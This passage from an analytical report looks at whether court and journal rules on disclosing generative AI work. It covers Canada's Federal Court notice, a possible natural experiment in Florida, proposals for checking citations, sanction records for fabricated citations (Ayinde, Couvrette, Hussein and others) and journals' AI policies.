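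Some lawyers may also have misjudged what the notice covers. In a video the court posted on YouTube, Diner said a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases on a point must declare it, even after checking that every case exists. He said AI translations must be declared too, but he exempted legal research software, although much of it now includes generative AI. Many readers would not guess all these rules from the notice's test, which is whether AI acted like a co-author. Research was the most common use of AI among the Texas lawyers who used it (53%), so if Canadian lawyers are similar, many could have left out a declaration in good faith.

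Even so, the gap is too large for these exceptions to explain. If only 1% of the 28,000 filings contained AI-written passages, the court should have received 280 declarations. The four it received would mean that fewer than one filer in 60 complied. If the share was one in 1,000, it should have received 28.

Crampton offered three explanations for the missing declarations: people weren't using AI, they didn't know about the notice, or they were deliberately ignoring it. The first can't explain many of them. There is some evidence for the other two, though the evidence that people ignored the notice deliberately comes from those who were caught. One immigration lawyer admitted relying on an AI research tool, Visto.ai, only after the court had issued several directions to produce the cases he cited, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court*.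 In another case, the Federal Court noted that a litigant knew about the rule and admitted using generative AI but had not filed a declaration. The evidence for ignorance is that Diner's video had a little over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it a few days after its release. None of this evidence covers people who hid their AI use but checked their citations, so it can't show how many declarations were missing because of ignorance and how many because of concealment.

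The court promised not to think worse of a document for declaring AI use, to make disclosure less risky. In the invented example given earlier, a promise like that was enough to make disclosure the better choice. Almost nobody in Canada took up the offer, either because lawyers feared their clients and opponents more than the judge or because they had never heard of it. In June 2025 the court amended its guidelines to warn of costs for failing to declare, as Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports. The same month, an associate judge ordered a lawyer to pay $100 personally. The court does not seem to have published a count since then that would show whether the warning worked.

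### Why rising totals prove little

Critics of disclosure rules often point to the growing number of fabricated citations. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that disclosure requirements "of all kinds are not working". It cites over 1,500 instances of fabricated citations that US courts and lawyers had caught in three years, more than 650 of them in the first five months of 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October, 1,264 of them from 2026.

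Not all counts show the problem growing. Henderson's article on the Denver appeals court reported that Charlotin was finding fewer cases worldwide in 2026. The two counts may cover different courts or periods. But even an undisputed rise would be little evidence about whether disclosure rules work, because most courts don't have one and the totals combine courts with and without them. Neither the National Law Review article nor any other published study seems to compare filings in courts that have such a rule with similar filings in courts that don't.

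Over the same period, the share of Texas lawyers who use AI doubled, and people without lawyers began to file much more. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that by mid-2025, docket entries from self-represented plaintiffs in the first 180 days of a case were 158% above their average before AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake cases and judges sometimes find them. Both also have more reason to check for fake cases after three years of headlines about them.

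Free ChatGPT did not become steadily more reliable at legal citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive default versions the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. That rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which take longer to check. The experiment doesn't cover models released in 2026, which may well do better.

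A disclosure rule could work even while the total number of false citations rises, as the example below shows. The shares of AI use come from the Texas survey and are treated as shares of briefs. The other numbers are invented. Between the two years, the rule halves the risk that an AI-assisted brief contains a fabricated citation.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs filed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
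| Briefs written with AI | 300 | 620 |
| Share of those with a fabricated citation | 10% | 5% |
| Briefs with a fabricated citation | 30 | 31 |
| Share that somebody notices and reports | 20% | 40% |
| Reported cases | 6 | 12 |

Reported cases of false citations can double even when a disclosure rule works as intended. They can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. If they fall in 2027, the reason could be better chatbots, and courts that never asked about AI would see the same fall.

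### Checking, giving up or hiding

Lawyers could respond to a disclosure rule in three ways. They could check their work. Judge Kang in California had this in mind when he told Law360 that his order was a way to educate people, since lawyers kept telling courts they hadn't known that AI makes things up (*Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*). Lawyers could also avoid AI, as *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* warned in 2023. Or they could keep using AI as before and hide it.

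Each of these would leave different traces, and so would a rule that nobody has read.

| What lawyers do | Disclosures | AI-written text in filings | Filings with fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check more carefully and disclose | Many | About the same | Fewer |
| Stop using AI | Few | Less | Fewer |
| Hide their AI use | Few | About the same | The same, or somewhat fewer |
| Don't know about the rule | Few | About the same | The same |

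Hiding AI use could slightly reduce errors, because a fabricated citation is the mistake most likely to expose it. A lawyer who has decided not to tell the judge about using ChatGPT has a selfish reason to look up every case. A fall in errors therefore wouldn't prove that a disclosure rule had made lawyers more honest.

Only the first column has any real data, all of it from Canada. It is strong evidence against the idea that most lawyers there check and disclose, though some may check without disclosing. The hands raised at conferences suggest that lawyers did not give up AI altogether, but they may have stopped using it for court documents. A detection estimate for filings before and after the notice would help settle that, but no one seems to have published one.

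The last two rows of the table would be hard to tell apart even with perfect data on filings. To distinguish lawyers who hid their AI use from those who didn't know about the rule, researchers would have to ask them whether they knew, preferably in an anonymous survey, and accept that some would lie.

### A possible test in Florida

Florida allows a comparison between courts that required disclosure of AI use and courts that did not. Several of its judicial circuits, including the two largest, required it in early 2026, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. On June 15 the state's highest court ended all the local requirements and made everyone who signs a filing promise that its citations are accurate.

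Researchers could draw random samples of filings from both groups of circuits for three periods: before the local orders, while they were in force, and after June 15. They would check every citation without knowing where the filing came from. They couldn't rely only on cases that judges had already caught, because a judge who has just issued an order about AI probably looks harder for fakes.

Suppose that, after June 15, filings with a fabricated citation rose from 8 to 9 per 1,000 in the disclosure circuits and fell from 12 to 10 per 1,000 elsewhere. The difference between a rise of 1 and a fall of 2 is 3, so losing the disclosure orders would seem to have added 3 such filings per 1,000. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the circuits and of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a better chatbot.

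However, the statewide promise introduced in June was a smaller change in Palm Beach than in a circuit with no order, because the Palm Beach order had already made filers who used AI certify their citations. In the example, the new promise might account for all of the improvement elsewhere, even if disclosure had no effect. The earlier comparison, between the period before the local orders and the period when they were in force, avoids this problem, but it would measure disclosure and certification together because the Palm Beach order required both.

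The orders were also short-lived. Palm Beach's lasted about ten weeks, and Canada's experience suggests that many lawyers would not have heard of it in that time. Circuits may have adopted orders because they had just had a bad run of fake cases, and the number of fake cases would then probably have dropped anyway. Many lawyers also work in more than one circuit. A lawyer who began checking citations for a judge in Miami would presumably keep doing so when filing elsewhere, which would make the orders look less effective than they were.

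Sample size may be the biggest obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 per 1,000 in this example, researchers would need about 34,000 filings in each of the four groups. That is about 136,000 filings in total, too many to check the citations by hand.

A court elsewhere could run a better-controlled experiment by showing a question about AI to a random half of the people who use its electronic filing system. It would still have to check a lot of citations, but differences between Miami and the rest of Florida wouldn't affect the comparison.

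### Checking the citations instead

Some lawyers would rather have courts target false citations directly. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes a rule that every citation in an electronic filing must link to the source on an official site or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case will find no source for it. New York's Commercial Division has allowed judges to require such links since 2020.

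The proposed rule exempts self-represented litigants, the people most likely to cite a fake case, unless the court orders otherwise. Lawyers can also opt out by certifying in good faith that their office technology makes linking too burdensome.

The 2026 National Law Review article goes further and proposes requiring lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. The filing system would compare the citations with the attachments and reject the document if one was missing. The article says an invented case "could never pass this authentication", but when the court in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the missing cases, he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. A system that only checks whether a file is attached would accept those. It would need to compare each attachment with an official copy, and if it could do that, there would be little reason to make lawyers attach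 the cases.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested automated checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, when briefs were unlikely to contain AI-generated text, and planted errors in half. They added 300 chatbot-written case summaries, most of them wrong. They then asked several AI models to find the errors using legal databases and the web.

OpenAI's GPT-5 found the most errors, catching 84.4% of them. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, so a clerk relying on it would mostly be checking false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code software, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. Real briefs contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so a higher proportion of flags would be false alarms. Newer models than these two are available, though, and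 would probably do better.

The table compares the three measures, and its last column shows the share of planted errors that GPT-5 caught. The first two figures come from a blog post by Liu and colleagues, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the other three come from their paper. GPT-5's overall score is slightly lower in the blog post (82.8%).

| Error | Link to each case | Copy of each case | AI check |
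|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Caught | Caught, unless the copy is fake too | 100% |
| The citation belongs to a different case | Caught if someone opens the link | Caught if the system compares names | 97.1% |
| The page number is wrong | Only if someone reads the page | Only if someone reads the page | 52.8% |
| The quotation is not in the case | Only if someone looks for it | Caught if the system searches the text | 95.2% |
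| The case does not support the argument | Only if someone reads the case | Only if someone reads the case | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch mainly because free databases often lack the official ones. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Cases missing from a database cause a worse problem, because models may flag correct citations to them as errors. The test contained 132 correct citations that had no match in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly two thirds.

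A court that automatically rejected flagged filings would therefore turn away people whose citations were correct. This would most hurt those who can't pay for Westlaw to prove their citations are real. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues propose a milder system that flags possible problems at or before filing, along with free public access to all court opinions. Canada is closer to free access than the United States. Its free database, CanLII, covers all the country's courts, so a tribunal in Ontario could reasonably tell a litigant that checking a citation takes "a simple search". Flagging seems clearly better than rejection for now. It would also help with ordinary mistakes, since the models found more than ten of the lawyers' own typing errors in the original briefs.

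Citations to real cases that don't support the argument are harder to detect automatically than citations to invented ones. A computer can check whether a case exists by matching its name and number against a list, but someone has to read and understand the decision to tell whether it supports the argument. Liu and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania brief that used a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about what people suing for defamation must prove, which the decision doesn't address. With a link or an attached copy, the judge could discover this in a few minutes, but no filing system would have stopped the brief.

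GPT-5's 83.2% probably overstates how well such a tool would work on real filings, because many of the planted misdescriptions reversed or plainly changed what a court had decided. Lawyers more often stretch a case, for example by presenting a passing remark as a firm rule, and experienced judges might disagree about whether they have gone too far. Software can flag doubtful passages, but a court shouldn't let it decide whether a lawyer has misdescribed a case.

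Lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots existed. Forrest, a former federal judge, told Martinson that lawyers often cited cases to her that did not support their arguments. AI may have made this more common, even among people who use professional tools. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings in which every case is real but nobody seems to have thought about the argument. Texas has proposed making signers also promise that their quotations and holdings (what a court decided) are not fabricated. This would at least put lawyers on notice, but enforcing it would require checking whether a summary is fair, which is hard.

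None of these measures depends on anyone admitting to using AI, so they would work even on briefs by lawyers who hide it. They would also make hidden use harder to discover. If a filing system caught every invented case before the judge saw it, it would remove the main risk of hiding AI use.

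## What do the records of sanctions show?

Courts have punished hundreds of lawyers and litigants over their use of AI, nearly always for relying on false material, lying about where it came from, or both. No reported decision seems to punish anyone merely for failing to disclose AI use. Lawyers who admit a mistake at once tend to fare better than those who deny or disguise it, but with enough exceptions that they can't count on leniency.

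### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began compiling *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. He gathers decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on November 23.

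Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference. These include decisions that found or implied reliance on invented material, and some in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Many entries are only warnings or orders to explain an error, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

Even the use of AI is often inferred. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. In 466 of them, the AI tool was listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri case in the database, the court accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person rather than AI had caused the errors.

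The database is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, but it has gaps there too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three early-June counts of American cases. Charlotin's database had 1,058 cases, while the research service Lexis had put warning labels on 889 and its competitor Westlaw on 797. Only about 340 of Charlotin's cases came from state courts, although those courts hear the great majority of American lawsuits. State trial judges publish few of their rulings, so the database probably misses many of their cases.

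Robert's quarterly figures show the fall in new cases mentioned earlier, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government reported that the whole database held about 712 in late December 2025. He therefore seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

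### Who gets caught?

Self-represented litigants account for most of the American cases, and Canadian and British lists show the same pattern. Law Times (2026), in *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs*, gives figures from Courtready, a Canadian website, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British collection.

| List | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
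|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Charlotin, October 2026) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Canada (Courtready, June 2026) | 168 | 81% | 19% |
| United Kingdom (Lee, October 2026) | 100 | 64% | 18% |

The rest of the British entries are mixed or unclear. Lee's self-represented group includes lawyers who represent themselves. None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

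American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 12, 2026. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 of these cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. She read the court orders to identify the responsible lawyer and looked up the size of each firm.

About 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case. One appeared in four within 30 days, though he may have filed some of the papers before the first judge complained.

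Pfefferkorn's explanation is heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. This is plausible, but she did not compare her figures with the share of lawsuits that small firms handle, so the 90% doesn't show how much more often their lawyers make these mistakes. Large firms also have more people to check citations before filing, so their lawyers could use AI just as much, and hide it just as often, without appearing in the database.

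### What penalties do courts impose?

Vaquill found a monetary sanction above one dollar in only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. The median was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which depend on how much work the opponent did. The database records a professional sanction, such as a referral to the state bar, in 116 of the entries.

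Self-represented litigants usually receive lighter penalties than lawyers. An older copy of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from November 4 to 18, 2025, of which 24 concerned lawyers and 24 concerned self-represented litigants. Six of the lawyers had to pay money, compared with one self-represented litigant, who had to pay $100. Ten other self-represented litigants received a warning.

Penalties for similar errors also vary widely. Three lawyers' cases from those two weeks each involved three or four invented decisions. A Connecticut lawyer paid $500. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. In *Valve v. Rothschild*, where the filing also contained six false quotations, the database lists no penalty. Counsel in that case had apologised to the court in an open letter, but the entries don't show how the other two lawyers responded.

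The false material can include testimony as well as legal citations. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal that contained fictitious police testimony generated by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

### Is anyone punished only for not disclosing AI use?

Charlotin's database is unlikely to contain a sanction for nondisclosure alone, because it normally includes only decisions involving invented material. The decisions applying disclosure rules don't include one either. In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas*, the court sanctioned the lawyer for invented quotations, and in *Mayar*, the judge declined to strike a motion that lacked only its AI certificate.

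The nearest case is *Hussein v Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), in which an immigration lawyer admitted using AI only after four directions from Canada's Federal Court. Associate Judge Catharine Moore wrote that revealing it so late "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court", as Bennett Jones reports. She then invited the lawyer to argue why he should not personally pay the costs.

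He replied that he had trusted the AI tool in good faith, had been short of time because his client was slow to give instructions, and had not charged for the work. He also apologised. Moore accepted that much of this counted in his favour, but wrote that the "real issue" was "the failure to declare that use". The lawyer's letter had not mentioned the court's notice on AI. She ordered him to pay $100.

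The sum was so low partly because the government's lawyers had not responded to any of the court's four directions. Moore also thought that they should have told the court about the fake cases if they had noticed them, and she did not want their client to profit from their silence.

Moore's decision comes closer than any other here to treating non-disclosure as an offence in itself, but she also based the award on the lawyer's reliance on nonexistent cases. Chief Justice Crampton told Schmitz that the court had detected the AI use because of two fake citations. If the lawyer had corrected them and still not disclosed the AI use, he would have broken the same rule, but the judge would probably have taken no action.

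A few weeks later, in *Lloyd’s Register Canada Ltd. v Choi* (2025), the Federal Court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay a larger amount, $500 in costs, and removed the litigant's motion papers from its file. The litigant had used AI without declaring it and cited a case that did not exist.

Both sums are much smaller than the $31,150 that the Law Society Tribunal in Ontario ordered Shahryar Mazaheri to pay in 2026. Courtready calls it the largest costs order over AI-fabricated citations by any Canadian court or tribunal, and the previous record was $17,550. Mazaheri, a lawyer whose licence had been suspended since November 2024, represented himself and filed two motions, one to lift or change the suspension and one to exclude the Law Society's evidence. He used AI to prepare written arguments and affidavits for these motions and didn't check the results, which cited both invented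 cases and real but irrelevant ones.

The tribunal called his "irresponsible use of artificial intelligence" a "significantly aggravating factor" and said he should bear the full costs of his actions. As Law Times describes it, the tribunal faulted him for inadequate checking rather than for nondisclosure. The order also compensated the Law Society for answering his motions, so the $31,150 does not reflect his misuse of AI alone. Moore notes in the decision that Ontario's civil courts require lawyers to certify that their authorities are authentic but do not require them to disclose AI use.

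There is therefore no known decision in which failure to disclose AI use was the only breach. A judge may have dealt with such a case in an unpublished order, but it would be hard to find.

### Why careful concealment leaves no record

The database leaves out hidden AI use that causes no errors, and errors that nobody notices. An error that somebody does notice is included only if a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

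Records of sanctions can give a badly distorted picture of people who hide AI use. Suppose 1,000 lawyers hide it from a court. Of these, 900 check every citation and 100 check none. Thirty of those 100 cite a fake case, and judges issue decisions about ten of the thirty. Someone who read only those ten decisions might conclude that lawyers who hide AI use don't check their work, although 900 of the 1,000 did.

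A lawyer is also less likely to be caught when the opponent has no lawyer than when a large firm is on the other side. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, the Connecticut case with the $500 fine, the other side had no lawyer. The judge pointed out that this left no adversary who could alert the court to the fake citations, and the court had to investigate them itself.

The records are therefore much better evidence about bad checking than about concealment. They do show what people say when a judge asks them about a fake case.

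### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The English High Court's decision in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), usually called *Ayinde*, describes a lawyer's denial of using AI in unusual detail. Two judges considered that lawyer's case together with an unrelated one in which the lawyer admitted his mistake.

Frederick Ayinde was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, drafted a claim that cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number given for one of them belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates.

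The council's solicitor wrote on February 4, 2025 that he could not find the cases. A month later, the law centre that had hired Forey sent a reply in her words. The reply gave no explanation for the errors, which it called "cosmetic" and "easily explained".

At a hearing in April, Forey said she kept a box of copied cases and a list summarising them, and had dragged one of the references from the list into the claim. The judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, replied that she could not have photocopied that case because it did not exist. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, but said he could not decide whether she had used AI.

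Forey later denied in a witness statement that she had used AI for legal research. In a second statement, filed the evening before the next hearing, she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases, because she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice.

The two judges saw only two possible explanations. Either Forey had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which is punishable by up to two years in prison. The court could therefore conclude that the threshold for contempt proceedings was met without knowing whether she had used AI.

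The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister. Its reasons included her inexperience, the disputed facts, possible failures by the people who trained her, and the investigation she already faced. It referred her to the barristers' regulator, as Mr Justice Ritchie had already done, and warned that its leniency was not a precedent.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on 45 citations, and 18 of the cases did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI, and Hussain had used the research without checking it. Both men admitted this and apologised. Hussain also reported himself to his regulator and withdrew from all his court work.

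The court referred Hussain to the regulator but found no ground for contempt proceedings, because he had not known the cases were fake. One of them was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge deciding the application, so a deliberate attempt to fool her would have been bound to fail.

Forey's denial was dangerous because negligence alone, such as trusting a chatbot's citations, is not contempt in England. Falsely denying having used the chatbot adds a lie to a judge. Comparing Forey with Hussain doesn't isolate the effect of candour, though, because the court also believed Hussain's account of what he had known. It listed an "immediate, full and truthful explanation" as only one of seven factors in choosing a response, alongside others such as the cost to the other side.

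Lawyers can also lose a case over fake citations without any finding that they used AI. In *Bandla*, which the *Ayinde* judgment summarises, a solicitor who had been struck off (removed from the profession) cited 25 non-existent cases in his appeal and denied using AI. The judge threw out the appeal because the solicitor had neither withdrawn nor explained the citations.

Some denials of AI use are harder to assess. In Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2026), a lawyer's written argument cited real cases with correct references but attributed invented quotations to them. The judge suspected "the next generation of AI hallucinations", but the lawyer denied using AI.

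### Admitting and disguising errors in American courts

Several American judges have said that a more honest response would have led to a lighter penalty. The table is based on Vaquill's account of the orders and Charlotin's entry for *Valve*.

| Case | What the lawyers did about the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Valve v. Rothschild* (Washington, 2025) | Apologised in an open letter after a warning | No penalty listed |
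| *Fletcher v. Experian* (federal appeals court, 2026) | Did not accept responsibility and was not forthcoming, in the court's view | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (federal appeals court, 2026) | Filed a motion to correct the errors without disclosing AI use or apologising | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before that court |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
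| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025 and 2026) | Deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they had supported | $110,204.38 |

In *Lnu*, the court said that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised in that motion. It told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately "and disclose its source". In effect, this is a duty to disclose AI use only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't depend on any rule about declaring AI in advance. The court also made the lawyers' firm file a certification for two years.

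In *Couvrette*, the court described quietly removing a fake case from a brief as a coverup. Deleting the citation does not correct the brief, because the brief still makes the legal claim that the invented case was cited to support, now without support.

A Delaware decision from November 2026 suggests that taking responsibility helps. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them, in sanctions of $3,000, but not the third, who was local counsel (a lawyer based in the area who works with a legal team from elsewhere). He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

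His smaller part in the mistake could explain the result as well as his attitude does. LoDuca was in a similar position in *Mata v. Avianca*, but he lied to the court and was sanctioned for it.

Other lawyers made things worse after the court had punished them. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. An earlier sanction had already ended the case, a penalty that can hurt a client as much as the lawyer. In Florida, an appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*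 emphasises his lack of remorse, though with that many errors an apology might not have spared him the penalty.

### Is candour reliably rewarded?

Hussain admitted everything and still faced a regulator's investigation. According to the *Ayinde* judgment, public criticism alone will rarely be enough for a lawyer who puts fake material before a court, so an English lawyer who confesses can still expect a referral in most cases.

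Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, admitted using AI and lost his right to practise (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Kumar*, 2026). He was already facing proceedings over a criminal conviction for employing someone with no right to work. His written defence in March 2026 contained misleading quotations and citations. On April 9 he emailed the regulator to admit that he had used AI, but he had also used AI to draft that email, and it contained more false citations. He admitted this four days later.

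The tribunal struck him off in July, although the regulator had not accused him of dishonesty. It was the tribunal's first case involving a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The case is weaker evidence against confessing than it seems, because the conviction was also a reason for striking him off, and his first confession repeated the misconduct it was meant to correct.

A quick correction can also fail to prevent sanctions if the explanation is poor. In *Gittemeier*, the insurer's lawyers reported two wrong citations a week after filing, before the court had ordered them to explain. They blamed typing errors and impaired vision. The judge acknowledged their promptness but found the explanation "simply not credible" because whole names, dates and courts were wrong. The database lists a costs order, a $1,000 fine and an order for one lawyer to withdraw. The audit suggested that a person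 caused the errors. If so, the lawyers were sanctioned even though they were right that AI was not to blame.

Law Times reports that a Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading a court about AI use. Someone who has already lied may therefore risk more by admitting it than by continuing to lie, particularly if nobody can prove that AI was involved.

The records probably understate how often a prompt admission ends the matter. When an opponent points out a fake case and the lawyer quickly corrects the filing and apologises, the judge may never write about it. The prompt admissions in the database are therefore disproportionately ones that did not end the matter.

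Judges' statements about candour are better evidence, but they describe penalties the judges did not impose, and a judge who wants to encourage honesty has a reason to promise leniency. A fairer test would be to sort the 587 American lawyer entries by how quickly and fully each lawyer admitted the error, then compare the penalties in cases with a similar number of fake citations. Nobody seems to have done this. It would require reading each order, because the database has no column for how the lawyer responded.

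## What do journals require, and how many authors comply?

Most leading journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, but few published papers contain a disclosure. In the largest study, 0.43% of papers from early 2025 had one. Higher rates are possible, since 40% of the papers at one computer science conference and 64% at another included a disclosure. In academic publishing, researchers can also compare how many authors disclose AI use with how much AI-written text authors produce. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for court filings.

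### The main rules

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, issued its position on AI tools less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. It ruled out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest. Authors who use AI for writing, images or data must explain in the methods or a similar section which tool they used and how. The American Mathematical Society adopted the same statement and reprints it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

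The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Use of AI by Authors* that journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI. Authors who did should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. Under the guidance, hiding AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

Three large publishers, Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, also bar AI as an author and require disclosure of its use. They differ mainly in their rules on AI help with language. The table draws on Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* and *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025).

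| Rule | Where authors disclose AI use | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| COPE, 2023 | Methods or a similar section | No exemption stated |
| ICMJE, 2026 | Cover letter and paper | No exemption stated |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | A separate declaration before the references; Methods if AI was part of the research | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks, basic reference managers, and accessibility tools for disabled authors |
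| Springer Nature, 2026 | A declaration at the end; Methods if AI was part of the research | No exemption stated; authors should declare even copy editing |
| Wiley, 2025 | In the paper, for example in the acknowledgements | Spelling, grammar and general editing |

If a chemist asks a chatbot to rewrite the clumsy sentences in a paper, Wiley's 2025 guidelines seem to exempt this from disclosure as general editing. Elsevier requires disclosure when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). If a Wiley journal rejected the paper, the chemist would need to add a declaration before submitting it to an Elsevier journal.

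Springer Nature exempted AI copy editing from disclosure on an earlier page, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, but now tells authors to declare it. However, the risk framework in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) lists polishing language as a low-risk use for which disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which sounds more like advice than a requirement. An author who read only the framework could leave out the declaration in good faith.

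### More than 5,000 journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examines whether journals' AI policies affect what researchers do. It covers 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One of those two explained that its staff could not screen for AI consistently. The researchers found no policy at another 1,529 journals. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

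He and Bu then estimated how much of the text came from AI, using the adjectives in the papers' abstracts. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 11% of sentences written by chatbots. If it appears in 3% of the sentences published in a given month, the best guess is that chatbots wrote 20% of them, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% is 3%. The real method uses many adjectives to find the mixture of human and chatbot text that fits best.

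The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. This was true in every broad field, in English-speaking and other countries, and in journals with many or few open-access papers. Three other detection methods showed similar trends.

The growth of AI text is a poor test of the policies, though the paper's title suggests that they failed. Nearly all of them allow AI and require authors to disclose it, so AI text could have grown just as fast if every author had complied. Only the 27 bans were meant to stop it, and He and Bu grouped those with the disclosure rules because there were too few to analyse separately. They acknowledge that preventing AI use may not be the policies' real aim.

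The comparison is weak even as a test of whether policies discourage AI use, because He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it since 2023. Papers also take months to get from submission to publication, so some published after a policy began may have been submitted before it. Their statistical test also seems to rest on only about 30 monthly growth rates per group, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

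### Seventy-six disclosures

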